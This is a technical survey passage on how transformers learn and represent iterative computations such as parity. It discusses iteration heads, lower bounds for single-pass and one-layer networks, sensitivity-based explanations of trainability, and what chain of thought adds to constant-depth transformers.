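Cabannes and colleagues also tested how attention and the second MLP divide the work by training a network on copying and then retraining only its second MLP on parity. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs. The residual stream carries the last state to the second MLP even though copying doesn't require it, so the MLP only had to learn to combine that state with the bit fetched by attention.

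They take this as confirmation that the second MLP computes the successor function, but the experiment shows only that the MLP can do so when nothing else is free to change. In more general settings, they found that the second layer's value and output matrices and the final map to token scores shared this computation. The clean separation between fetching an item and updating the state therefore results partly from the experiment's setup.

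None of these tests altered the states that the network had written, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did so in small transformers, most with four layers. The networks learned to multiply a sequence of elements from a finite group, writing the running product after each one, which is an iterative task in the same sense. On A5, a group of 60 elements in which the order of multiplication matters, they were right at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. The networks therefore depended on the content of the products they had written, but the test does not identify which heads read them.

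### Chain of thought, single pass and one layer

To test the effects of chain of thought and depth, Cabannes and colleagues compared three transformers on the polynomial task: one with two layers and a chain of thought, one with two layers that had to answer in a single pass, and one with a single layer and a chain of thought. They varied the embedding dimension and the maximum input length, and measured test accuracy after 1,000 epochs. They describe the results as unequivocally favouring chain of thought and two layers.

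A one-layer network is at a disadvantage because of how the sequence is laid out. When it is about to write the next state, its query depends only on the latest token and that token's position, not on where the input ended. If the latest token is at position 8, the network must read the first item of a seven-item input, the second of a six-item input, the third of a five-item input or the fourth of a four-item input. One head cannot find the end of the input and then use that location to choose where to read. The single-pass network has two layers, but it has to compute the effect of up to 32 updates without writing out any intermediate states.

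Two-layer networks with a chain of thought were less accurate when their embedding dimension was smaller. The small networks' attention maps suggest that this was because the second head had trouble retrieving the right item. The first head still located the end-of-input token accurately. This pattern fits the idea that position subtraction is the part of the circuit that needs a high dimension.

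Cabannes and colleagues defined a peakiness score to compare many networks without inspecting each attention map by eye. A step of the chain counts as peaky if a head gives more than 50 per cent of its attention to the position that an ideal iteration head would read. That position is the end-of-input token in the first layer and the input item due at that step in the second. The score is the share of peaky steps in each sequence, averaged over many sequences.

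A threshold separates cases that an average of the raw weights would blur. The following heads are invented, with a chain of five steps:

| Head | Weight on the correct position at steps 1 to 5 | Average weight | Peakiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp throughout | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Diffuse throughout | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0 |
| Sharp at even steps only | 0.02, 0.98, 0.02, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

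The second and third heads have similar averages although they behave very differently. A drawback of the threshold is that weights of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. The score also measures only attention, not what the network does with the item it retrieves.

On the polynomial task, the first layer almost always learned to find the end of the input. The exceptions were networks trained only on very short inputs. These networks might have learned a separate method for each length. Scores for the second layer varied more, particularly at low dimensions. Networks learned other circuits more often on parity than on the polynomial task.

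These scores come from one run per combination of dimension and maximum length, with a fixed random seed. Neighbouring combinations sometimes gave noticeably different scores, which Cabannes and colleagues attribute to randomness between runs. The grids can show a trend with dimension, but not the probability that a particular setup will produce an iteration head.

### Transfer from the polynomial task to parity

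The polynomial task was easier to learn than parity, even though its rule looks more complicated. Cabannes and colleagues used this difference to test whether an iteration head learned on one task speeds up learning on another. For this experiment, they reduced the maximum length to 16 and the number of sequences per length to 512, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

Networks trained only on parity needed about 1,000 epochs to solve it. In the transfer runs, networks trained on the polynomial task for 200 epochs, by which time the iteration head had formed, and then solved parity after fewer than 30 epochs of training on it. The two stages together took less than a quarter as many epochs as training on parity alone.

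The researchers reset Adam's running record of past gradients when they switched tasks, so the benefit must have come from the network's weights. The peakiness scores indicate that the second-layer lookup survived the change of task. The speed-up is much better established than the scores for individual combinations of dimension and length, because it is based on 100 runs and each of those scores is based on one.

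Cabannes and colleagues offer an intuition for why parity is harder to learn than the polynomial task. Because parity ignores the order of the bits, many different circuits can compute it. During training, these circuits pull the weights in conflicting directions, which slows learning. The polynomial task depends on order, which rules out many of the alternatives. A network that already contains an iteration head starts close to one particular solution, so the conflict matters less.

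A complication is that a chain of parity states does depend on order. Swapping the first two bits of the running example gives 0 1 1 1 0, and the first state changes from 1 to 0. The network must still know which bits come first. Even so, parity leaves it more freedom at each step. It can compute s_4 from s_3 and x_4, as an iteration head does, or from s_2 and the sum of x_3 and x_4, or by counting the 1s among the first four bits. In the polynomial task, going back two states gives

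s_4 = (s_2 · x_3 + 1) · x_4 + 1 mod 11

and this treats x_3 and x_4 differently, so their sum is not enough. The intuition therefore survives in a modified form: parity allows more ways to compute each state, even though the sequence of states is fixed.

Peakiness scores varied widely between runs on parity, which gives some support to this explanation, because different runs may have learned different circuits. But the experiments did not measure the competing signals, and the tasks differ in their number of symbols (two for parity, eleven for the polynomial task) as well as their dependence on order. A network that fetches the wrong bit still predicts the next parity correctly half the time, whereas fetching the wrong item in the polynomial task usually leads to a wrong state. Parity may therefore give a weaker signal about where to attend. Addition modulo 11 would help distinguish the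 explanations, because it has eleven symbols and does not depend on order, but the paper reports no such experiment.

It also lacks a comparison with networks first trained on a task that does not produce an iteration head. Some of the speed-up could come from more general preparation, such as usable token and position vectors. The copying experiment partly addresses this concern. The attention layers were frozen after the switch, and the network still learned parity within 20 epochs, so what those layers had learned from copying was enough for parity.

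In their conference slides, Cabannes and colleagues describe the first task as "highly structured" and present the result as a reason to train on such tasks first. Both transfers they tested had parity as the target, so the experiments do not show whether training on parity first would help with the polynomial task, or whether the benefit extends to tasks with a different layout.

### Other circuits for the same tasks

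The comparison of chain of thought with a single pass came out differently on parity, where the single pass performed better with an embedding dimension of 32 and inputs of up to 32 bits. Cabannes and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5,000 epochs of training and changed how they generated the data. For lengths up to about ten, they split all possible strings evenly between training and testing, so the two sets did not overlap at those lengths.

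Their explanation is that 32 dimensions make position subtraction difficult, while adding up to 32 bits is comparatively easy. A head that attends equally to all the bits gives the MLP the information it needs to work out the number of 1s. From this count c, the MLP can compute the parity as

max(0, c) − 2 · max(0, c − 1) + 2 · max(0, c − 2) − …

which needs one hidden unit for each possible 1 in the input. For three 1s, for example, it gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Nothing in this method requires the network to know where any bit is.

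At higher dimensions, the advantage moved back towards chain of thought. Single-pass networks tended to overfit, matching the training data but doing worse on new strings, while networks with a chain of thought were more likely to learn the general rule. Cabannes and colleagues call this observation anecdotal. Chain of thought was better for the polynomial task, but for parity, whether it was better depended on the dimension and the length of the input, so the parity results do not support a general claim that chain of thought is better for networks of this size.

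He and colleagues found a similar split on longer inputs. Without a chain of thought, their networks remained fully accurate at length 128 when adding numbers modulo 60, where order doesn't matter, but did no better than guessing on A5. On a third group, A4 × Z5, the networks learned less than they could represent. Constant-depth circuits can in principle solve this task perfectly, but the trained networks were right only a quarter of the time because they had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and were guessing the rest.

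Cabannes and colleagues also found that a one-layer transformer learned to write correct chains of thought for parity. An iteration head needs two layers, so this network cannot have contained one. They conclude that fundamentally different circuits exist for the task, but they do not identify the one this network used. Correct intermediate states are therefore poor evidence of an iteration head, even in a network trained on the task for which the circuit was proposed.

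Some small two-layer networks learned a variant that Cabannes and colleagues could partly describe. In these networks, the second head attended only to every other input position. The researchers suggest that the first head copies the previous item into each input position, so that position 4, for instance, holds both x_3 and x_4. The second head can then read position 4 twice, once for each item.

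This sub-sampling circuit makes position subtraction easier because the second head has half as many positions to distinguish, just 16 for inputs of up to 32 items. But the network then has to select the right one of two items at each step, and the first head has to attend one position back while the network reads the input and to the end-of-input token while it writes the chain. The second layer's peakiness score would be only about half that of a standard iteration head, because it attends to the expected position only at every other step. A middling score can therefore come from an orderly circuit that differs from the expected one.

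In a larger transformer, with three layers and two heads per layer, Cabannes and colleagues found similar lookups spread across several heads in different layers. They could recognise the pattern because they already knew the two-layer circuit. Even in a network this small, a search for a single head that performs the whole retrieval could miss it.

When the position vectors had very few dimensions, networks trained on parity did not implement the iteration head at all. Cabannes and colleagues had expected the need for subtraction to produce the kind of regular structure that researchers associate with grokking, the sudden improvement of a network on new examples long after it has fitted the training data. They saw similar behaviour on the polynomial task when they kept the token vectors at 32 dimensions and restricted the position vectors to between 2 and 32. Freezing the position vectors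 instead of training them made little difference. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that the networks had more weights than they needed, so the other weights could adapt to whatever position vectors they were given.

A later experiment produced a different kind of circuit. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained a simplified four-layer transformer on subset parity, with 16 relevant bits out of 30. The chain of thought follows a tree, in which the first steps combine the relevant bits in pairs and later steps combine the results in pairs until one bit is left. The first of four training stages used the full chain, and each later stage replaced half of the remaining steps with padding. The error jumped at each of these changes and quickly returned to near zero.

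By the end, the network computed the parity from the input bits alone and was right on all the validation examples. In each layer, attention for each result concentrated on the two positions whose values are combined in the tree. Four such layers reduce 16 bits to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Unlike an iteration head, which reads one item at a time and reuses the same two layers at every step, this circuit uses each layer once. The training stages led the network through the tree level by level, so it did not discover the method unaided. But the result shows that a chain of thought can lead a transformer to attention patterns quite unlike an iteration head's, depending on the order of the steps and whether they remain visible.

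### From small transformers to large language models

Cabannes and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to large language models. Human writing and computer code contain many examples of multi-step reasoning. If small transformers form a reusable circuit when they train on such sequences, large ones probably do too, and can combine it with more specialised skills. On this view, adding code or mathematics to the training data might improve reasoning in ordinary English, because the model would learn circuits that it can use for both.

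The paper's introduction calls the idea "a credible explanation" of the reasoning abilities of current models, while the conference slides say only that transfer "might help explain" the value of mixing code into the training data. The evidence better supports the slides' weaker claim, since all the experiments used small transformers and synthetic tasks.

The transfer result is particularly hard to extend to language models. The polynomial task and parity have the same layout, so the position lookup was still correct after the switch. When a language model moves from code to English, the relevant facts can be anywhere in the text and take any number of tokens. To transfer in the proposed way, a circuit would have to find the next relevant item by its meaning or its role in the argument, and the experiments do not test this.

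The training data also favoured the circuit because every sequence contained every intermediate state, in order and without errors. In ordinary text, people skip steps, go back, and mention conclusions before reasons. A model trained on such text gets a less consistent signal to fetch one item at a time, and even in the small experiments, networks learned other methods when the task allowed it.

Evidence from inside large models is limited and has a different focus. *How to Think Step-by-Step* (Dutta et al., 2024) examined chain-of-thought reasoning in a large language model and reported that heads that move information between related concepts appeared in the first half of the network, while heads that write the answer appeared in the second half. This is compatible with retrieval followed by an update, but also with many other mechanisms. The retrieval heads that *Targeted Retrieval, Compact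 Representations* reports in Qwen and Gemma are a closer match. Showing that they form an iteration head would take the same kind of intervention that worked in the two-layer networks. Researchers would move a head's attention to the wrong item at one step and check whether the model then updates its state with that item.

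## Why parity is hard to compute in a single pass

A common argument for chain of thought is that transformers have constant depth and constant-depth networks cannot compute parity, so a transformer has to write out intermediate steps to solve it.

Any given transformer has a fixed depth, but that alone does not prevent it from computing parity. AC0 circuits and transformers with unique hard attention cannot compute parity, while TC0 circuits and some transformers with soft attention can, although all of these have constant depth. Trained transformers do struggle with parity on long inputs, as *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* points out, but the better explanation is that training rarely finds the weights that would work.

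### Hard attention and fixed inputs

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) provides the impossibility result behind the second premise, that hard attention cannot compute parity. Each hard-attention head reads only one position, but which position it reads can depend on the whole input, so the result does not follow just from the fact that every bit affects parity. For example, every bit also matters when checking whether a string consists entirely of 1s, yet a single head can do this by attending to a 0 if there is one.

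Hahn's proof fixes some of the input bits in advance so that the heads attend to them. Hahn calls this partial assignment a restriction. For example, if a head attends to the leftmost 1 in the string, fixing the first bit at 1 makes the head read position 1 whatever the other bits are. Hahn proves that for any hard-attention transformer, any fraction C below 1, and any long enough input of N bits, some restriction leaves at least CN bits free but makes the output depend on at most b bits, where b does not grow with N.

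Hahn's proof removes one layer at a time. For each head in the first layer, Hahn ranks the positions by the highest attention score they could reach. If a highly ranked position's bits are fixed so that it reaches its maximum score, the head never attends to any lower-ranked position. Every position has at least one head, so fixing bits separately for each head could use up all the bits. Hahn therefore picks most of the fixed bits at random and shows that some choice works for all the heads at once. Each vector leaving the first layer then depends on a bounded number of bits, so Hahn can treat that layer as part of the input encoding and repeat the argument on the next one.

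Once the proof has removed the last layer, a long input still has free bits that do not affect the output. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings. The proof holds for any feed-forward layers and any numerical precision, so larger feed-forward layers would not help. The argument does not apply to the all-1s task because fixing a single bit at 0 settles that task's answer, whereas parity is undetermined until every bit is fixed.

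The theorem guarantees failure only at some length, which may be enormous. If each vector entering a layer depends on b bits, then in the proof each vector leaving it depends on at most b(2^b · kH + 1) bits, where H is the number of heads per position and k is an integer that has to be large. Even with one head and k = 10, the bound is 21 bits after the first layer and more than 400 million after the second. Real failures may start at much shorter lengths, but the proof does not establish which lengths.

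Hao, Angluin and Frank later proved that constant-depth transformers with unique hard attention compute only functions in AC0 (recounted in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026). A classical circuit theorem shows that parity is not in AC0, so this result also implies that these transformers cannot compute parity.

### Soft attention and the influence of one bit

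A soft-attention head can read the whole input, but each position has little influence on the result. If a head averages 1,000 bits with equal weights, flipping one bit changes the average by 0.001.

Hahn proved a general version of this for any number of layers. Changing one input symbol, other than the last, changes the final vector at the last position by at most K/N, where N is the input length and K depends on the network's weights but not on N. Feed-forward layers can magnify a small difference, but only by a fixed factor, so the difference still shrinks toward zero as the input gets longer.

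Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, so a good model should give them very different predictions. Under Hahn's bound, the predictions become more alike as N grows, so cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answers, approaches the value for random guessing.

The bound does not limit accuracy. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5001 on every string is always right, although its cross-entropy is almost as bad as that of a coin toss. Hahn acknowledged this limitation and explained that proving results for soft attention as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, but for parity, such a result turned out to be false.

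### A transformer that computes parity

Parity belongs to TC0, but TC0 is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so its membership does not prove that a transformer can compute it. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, settled the question by writing out the weights of a soft-attention transformer that computes parity for inputs of every length. It has two layers, two heads per layer and nine-dimensional vectors.

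The network uses the position numbers to look up whether the count of 1s is odd. If the count is c, it finds position c and checks whether that position is odd or even, ignoring the bit stored there.

The string follows a classification token at position 0, where the network produces its answer. The running example 1 0 1 1 0 therefore has n = 6 positions and c = 3. The position vector for position i contains i/n and a code that is +1 when i is even and −1 when i is odd.

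| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | classification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position fraction i/n | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| Odd/even code | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Marker after the first MLP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

The first attention layer averages over all positions with equal weights. This gives every position the fraction c/n, here 3/6. It also gives 1/n, because exactly one of the n tokens is the classification token. The first MLP then compares c/n with the position's own i/n. It computes

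(1/n) · [max(0, c − i − 1) − 2 · max(0, c − i) + max(0, c − i + 1)]

which is 1/n at position c and zero everywhere else.

In the second layer, both heads attend from the classification token and average this marker across positions. One head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the network subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is positive if the marker is on an odd position and negative if it is on an even one. When n is even, its size is 2 tanh(β)/n², where β sets how strongly each head's attention is weighted towards its odd or even positions.

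With β = 1, the difference is about 0.042 in the running example, and the network gives "odd" a probability of 0.511. With n = 1,000, the probability of the correct answer is about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and measured perfect accuracy on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits. The network's cross-entropy quickly approached the worst value as the strings got longer. Both findings agree with Hahn's bound.

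Layer normalization can restore the model's confidence. It shifts a vector's entries to have a mean of zero and divides them by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that places the final score s in a vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). If ε is zero, normalization rescales this vector to a fixed size however small s is, so the cross-entropy can be as low as desired at any input length. Hahn assumes that no component can magnify differences without limit, so his bound does not apply here.

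Practical implementations use a positive ε. With a typical value of 0.00001, one normalization can magnify a vector by at most 1/√ε, or about 316, so the confidence again disappears on long inputs. Normalization never changes which answer the network scores higher, and the construction was already correct without it.

The position code i/n is less realistic because it depends on the length of the whole input, which is unavailable to a model with a causal mask before the input ends. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025), by Kozachinskiy and Steifer, replaced it with a code that depends only on the position. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a construction that works with a causal mask, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues added another in 2026.

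| Construction | Layers | Attention | Position code | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Soft | Depends on the input length | No causal mask |
| *A completely uniform transformer for parity* | 3 | Soft | Independent of length, with no stated limit on its growth | No causal mask |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | Hard | None, apart from a special first token | Layer normalization with ε = 0 |
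| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Soft | Independent of length, with polynomial growth | None; works with or without a causal mask |

The four-layer network also looks up position c, but its confidence does not fade as N grows. For its main building block, the score for position c exceeds every other score by a margin that grows at least as fast as N⁶, so softmax puts almost all its weight there. This is compatible with the 1/N limit, which applies only when attention scores stay within a fixed range. If all scores lie between −A and A, no position can receive more than e^(2A)/N of the weight. The four-layer network's scores are not confined to a fixed range because its position code includes terms such as i¹⁰. At position 1,000 this term is 10³⁰, which takes about 100 bits to write exactly.

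Hahn's theorem is easy to overstate. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, correctly describes it as a result about hard attention, but then claims that "transformers are provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale". The constructions above contradict this claim. Even Hahn's abstract, which claims limitations for both hard and soft attention, makes an exception for networks whose number of layers or heads increases with input length.

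Kurtulush uses the claim to support classifying ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, as a "sparse parity" task. Sparse parity depends on only a few of the input bits. A hard-attention network with the right weights can compute it using one head for each relevant bit, so Hahn's theorem would not apply anyway. Kurtulush also checked the classification with a language model, whose output matched it on only 1.5 per cent of the questions. The study's measured effects of chain of thought do not depend on this point.

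### The limits of a single layer

The constructions above need at least two layers. With one layer, some other part of the network has to grow with the input, and several 2026 papers show which parts and by how much.

The most exact result is for the simplest model, which has one attention layer and no MLP, and chooses between the answers 0 and 1 by comparing two linear scores. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) shows that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, even with vectors of any dimension and numbers of unlimited precision.

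With one head and two bits, the difference between the two scores is a fraction whose denominator, a sum of exponentials, is always positive. The sign of the numerator therefore determines the answer. The numerator is a sum of terms that each involve at most one bit, so the argument that rules out a linear readout for parity also applies here.

With k heads there are k fractions. Putting them over a common denominator gives a numerator made of products of k factors, where each factor involves at most one bit. If the input has k + 1 bits, every product leaves out at least one bit.

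We can sum the numerator over all 2^(k+1) strings, with a plus sign for even strings and a minus sign for odd ones. Each product in the numerator is missing at least one bit, and flipping that bit leaves the product unchanged but reverses its sign in the sum, so the terms cancel and the total is zero. If the network computed parity, the total would be positive, because the numerator would be positive or zero on even strings and negative on odd ones.

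To compute k bits with k heads, Rajaraman and colleagues give each head a different denominator: c + 1 for the first head, c + 2 for the second and so on, where c is the number of 1s. For two bits, one set of values that works (calculated here as an illustration) is

(c + 4.75)/(c + 1) − 8.75/(c + 2)

This equals 0.375 for c = 0, −0.042 for c = 1 and 0.063 for c = 2, so the sign alternates as parity requires. Each extra head allows one more sign change.

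*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) gives the same number of heads for parity. It also proves that position encodings do not reduce the number of heads needed for any function that depends only on the count of 1s.

A more powerful readout can take the place of some of the heads. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, adds the outputs of h heads and passes the sum through a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another. If the polynomials have degree at most p, the network can compute the parity of N bits only if

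hp ≥ N/4

For 1,000 bits, ten heads would need polynomials of degree at least 25. Increasing the dimension of the heads' outputs does not help. In the proof, each head is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2 in the input bits, so a network with h heads and polynomials of degree p is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2hp. A theorem by Paturi and Saks implies that a rational function with the right sign on every string of N bits must have degree at least N/2.

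Real transformers use an MLP instead of a rational function. Hsu extends the result to MLPs with bounded weights by approximating them with rational functions. For an MLP of constant depth ℓ and width m, the product h · m^ℓ must grow almost in proportion to N, unless the gap between the network's outputs for odd and even strings becomes extremely small.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues need no condition on that gap or on the size of the weights. They prove that a one-layer softmax transformer with an MLP cannot compute parity at every input length if the number of heads, the dimension and the MLP stay fixed as the input grows. This holds even if the position encodings depend on the input length and the numbers have unlimited precision. They do not calculate how large the heads or the MLP would have to be at a given length.

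The counting method computes parity with only one layer, which may seem to conflict with these results. In that layer, a head averages the bits and an MLP turns their count into the parity.

There is no conflict, because this MLP grows with the input, from 32 units for 32 bits to a million for a million bits. Hsu also notes that parity is easy for one layer if the MLP can grow with N. According to Chiang and Cholak, the feed-forward network for parity that Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986 also works only for strings of a fixed length.

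| One-layer model | Result for parity of N bits |
|---|---|
| Attention only, with a linear readout (Rajaraman and colleagues) | Exactly N heads are needed |
| h heads and a rational function of degree p (Hsu) | hp must be at least N/4 |
| Softmax attention with heads, dimension and MLP of fixed size (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) | Cannot compute it at every length |
| One head with equal weights and an MLP with N hidden units | Can compute it at the fixed length N |

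Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer networks to compute parity in a single pass on inputs of at most 32 bits, so their success is also consistent with the one-layer limits.

### Average sensitivity

The proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues relies on average sensitivity, a measure that also helps explain why parity is hard to learn. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x, written s(f, x), is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length N:

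as_N(f) = (1/2^N) · Σ_x s(f, x)

For parity, flipping any bit of any string changes the output, so the average sensitivity is N, the highest possible value. The average is much lower for AND, which is 1 only if all the bits are 1. For N = 10, the all-1s string is sensitive to ten flips, and each of the ten strings with a single 0 is sensitive to one. The other 1,013 strings are not sensitive to any, so the average is 20/1,024, or about 0.02.

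| Function | Average sensitivity, N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.02 | Practically 0 |
| Value of the first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 2.5 | About 25 |
| Parity | 10 | 1,000 |

AND depends on all its inputs, just as parity does, but for almost every string, flipping any single bit leaves the value of AND unchanged. A network that always outputs 0 gets AND right on 1,023 of the 1,024 strings of length ten, but gets parity right on only half of them.

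Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the output of a fixed one-layer transformer depends only on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities in the input bits, with degrees that do not grow with N. A theorem by Kane then limits the transformer's average sensitivity to roughly √N, apart from logarithmic factors. Parity exceeds this limit on long enough inputs. The limit can hardly be lowered, since one head with equal weights can compute majority, whose average sensitivity also grows as √N.

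### Why training misses the solutions

A second layer allows a transformer to represent parity, but training also has to find the right weights. Chiang and Cholak tried to train networks with the same position encodings and the same number of layers and heads as their solution. The networks did not learn parity, even with many different training settings.

They varied only the weight used to compute c/n in their own solution (with ε = 0). Accuracy was perfect at the correct value of 1, but near that value the cross-entropy rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have had difficulty returning to the solution after even a small change to the weight.

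Suppose a string has 1,000 bits, of which 500 are 1s. If the weight is 1.001 instead of 1, the network computes a count of 500.5, halfway between an even and an odd number. At 1.002 the count is 501 and the answer is wrong. At 1.004 the count is 502 and the answer is right again. Strings with other counts reach these points at different weights, so when the weight isn't exactly 1, their errors don't consistently favor raising or lowering it. On a ten-bit string with five 1s, the weight would have to reach 1.2 before the count was off by one.

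*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), by Hahn and Rofin, gives a general explanation for this fragility. They measure sharpness, how much small random changes to the weights affect the loss. For transformers that are wide enough relative to their depth, they prove a lower bound on sharpness that increases with the average sensitivity of the function the network computes. The loss surface around a solution for parity therefore becomes steeper without limit as inputs get longer.

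The cause is again that each bit has little influence. To react strongly to any one of 1,000 bits, the network must greatly magnify small differences, and in their analysis it does this through layer normalization. A small change in the weights disrupts this magnification and usually makes the network much less sensitive. Networks that compute highly sensitive functions are therefore isolated from one another in the space of possible weights, and a training run that starts elsewhere has little to guide it towards one.

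Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers on a less sensitive task, reporting the first bit of a string, which shows how much the difficulty depends on the number of bits that affect the answer. Hahn's bound covers this task too, because flipping the first bit changes the answer. Transformers learned the task, but those trained on short strings did worse on long ones. After training on lengths up to ten, they were hardly better than random guessing at length 1,000. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length solved the problem, because it kept the head's weight on the first position as the string grew.

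The same remedy doesn't work for parity. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head can give nearly all the weight to one important bit but not to each of 1,000 bits. Hahn and Rofin conclude that scaling the scores this way, at least in the first layer, does not remove the difficulty of sensitive functions.

Their theorem describes the solutions but does not prove that training can never reach one. It also concerns what happens as inputs get longer, so it does not predict the length at which training will fail. Besides the 32-bit parity networks, transformers that He and colleagues trained without a chain of thought could add 128 numbers modulo 60, even though changing any one number changes the result. High sensitivity alone therefore doesn't make a task unlearnable at moderate lengths.

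Chiang and Cholak treat perfect accuracy, low cross-entropy and successful training as separate questions. Their construction without layer normalization has perfect accuracy but poor cross-entropy. Adding layer normalization with ε set to zero also gives it low cross-entropy, but doesn't make it learnable. Chain of thought can therefore help with parity even though some transformers can compute it in a single pass. When a network writes every intermediate state, each new state depends on only two bits, the last state and the next input, so the average sensitivity of each step is 2 regardless of input length.

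## What constant-depth transformers can compute with intermediate steps

A longer chain of thought lets a constant-depth transformer carry out a longer sequential computation. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how the set of solvable problems grows with the number of intermediate tokens. For an input of length N, about log N tokens add little to what the transformer can compute in a single pass, about N tokens are enough to simulate any finite automaton, and polynomially many tokens let it solve exactly the problems in P.

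A finite automaton has a fixed list of states, reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state from a fixed table. The sets of strings that automata can recognise are called regular languages. The strings with an odd number of 1s form a regular language, which an automaton with two states can recognise.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) proves similar results for soft attention and very low precision. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn et al., 2025) covers soft attention and chains of unlimited length. In the table, width is the number of entries in each vector, and a uniform model uses the same weights for every input length.

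| Steps | What the model can compute | Attention | Precision | Width | Uniform | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or about log N | Only problems in AC0 | Soft | Constant | Up to polynomial | Not required | Li and colleagues |
| None, or about log N | Only problems in TC0 | Soft | Log | Up to polynomial | Not required | Li and colleagues |
| About N | All regular languages, and more | Average hard | Log | Fixed | Yes | Merrill and Sabharwal |
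| Polynomial in N | Exactly P | Average hard | Log | Fixed | Yes | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial in N | Exactly P/poly | Soft | Constant | Proportional to log N | No | Li and colleagues |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can | Soft | Grows with the chain | Fixed | Yes | Jiang and colleagues |

The AC0 and TC0 rows are upper limits, which no choice of weights can exceed. The rows for regular languages and Turing machines state what some choice of weights achieves. The rows for P and P/poly do both. (P/poly is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve without any uniformity requirement.)

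### Why logarithmically many steps add little

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that log-precision transformers with about log N intermediate steps can solve only problems in L, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with working memory proportional to log N. L contains TC0 and may be larger. Li and colleagues later tightened the limit to TC0 with a short argument.

Suppose the input has 1,000 symbols and the chain consists of ten binary tokens. Only 2^10 = 1,024 chains are possible, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel. For each token in a candidate chain, the circuit checks whether the transformer would write that token given the input and the tokens before it. These ten checks can also run in parallel, because the candidate already supplies every token. Only the chain that the transformer would write passes all ten, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer.

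In general, c · log_2 N binary tokens allow N^c chains, which is polynomial in N. The circuit therefore still has polynomial size and constant depth, so if a single pass is in TC0, a computation with logarithmically many steps is too. With 1,000 tokens instead of ten, the circuit would need 2^1000 copies.

Li and colleagues proved the TC0 limit for numbers with a fixed decimal point and left open whether it holds for floating-point numbers, which also have an exponent. Kolaitis and Sengupta now list the limit as holding for soft attention with log precision in general. Even before the limit was tightened, Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem that logarithmically many steps would help solve.

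### Simulating an automaton

To simulate an automaton, the transformer writes one state per token. At each step it must find the next input symbol, as an iteration head does. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction finds this symbol using counts instead of learned position vectors.

In their layout, a start marker is at position 0, followed by the input and then the states, beginning with s_0. For the running example 1 0 1 1 0, the inputs are at positions 1 to 5 and the states s_0, s_1 and s_2 are at positions 6, 7 and 8. To write s_3, the network at position 8 must find the input at position 3.

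One head at position 8 attends equally to the start marker and the earlier state tokens, three tokens in all. The value is 1 at the start marker and 0 elsewhere, so the head returns 1/3. Each input position j similarly obtains the number 1/j by averaging over everything before it. The network then has to find the input position whose number is also 1/3.

A plain product of query and key would fail, because 1/3 times 1/j is largest at j = 1. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore use layer normalization to turn each pair of numbers into a vector of length 1, which they call the layer-norm hash:

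φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²)

The dot product of φ(a, 1) and φ(b, 1) is 1 if a = b and less than 1 otherwise. For a = 1/3, the five input positions score 0.894, 0.990, 1, 0.997 and 0.992, so hard attention picks position 3. A feed-forward layer then looks up the new state in the automaton's table. After the last state, the network uses one more token to accept or reject, so the total number of steps is proportional to N.

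This construction needs no position encodings, and the same weights work at every input length, whereas the iteration heads that Cabannes and colleagues found subtract learned position vectors and are tied to the lengths seen in training. But the hash relies on hard attention. At position 100, the nearest wrong position scores only about 5 billionths less than the right one. By the same rough calculation as for position codes on a circle, a softmax head would have to multiply its scores by about a billion to put 99 per cent of its weight on the right position.

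The proof also assumes "projected pre-norm", in which a layer can select part of a vector and normalize only that part. Standard transformers normalize the whole vector.
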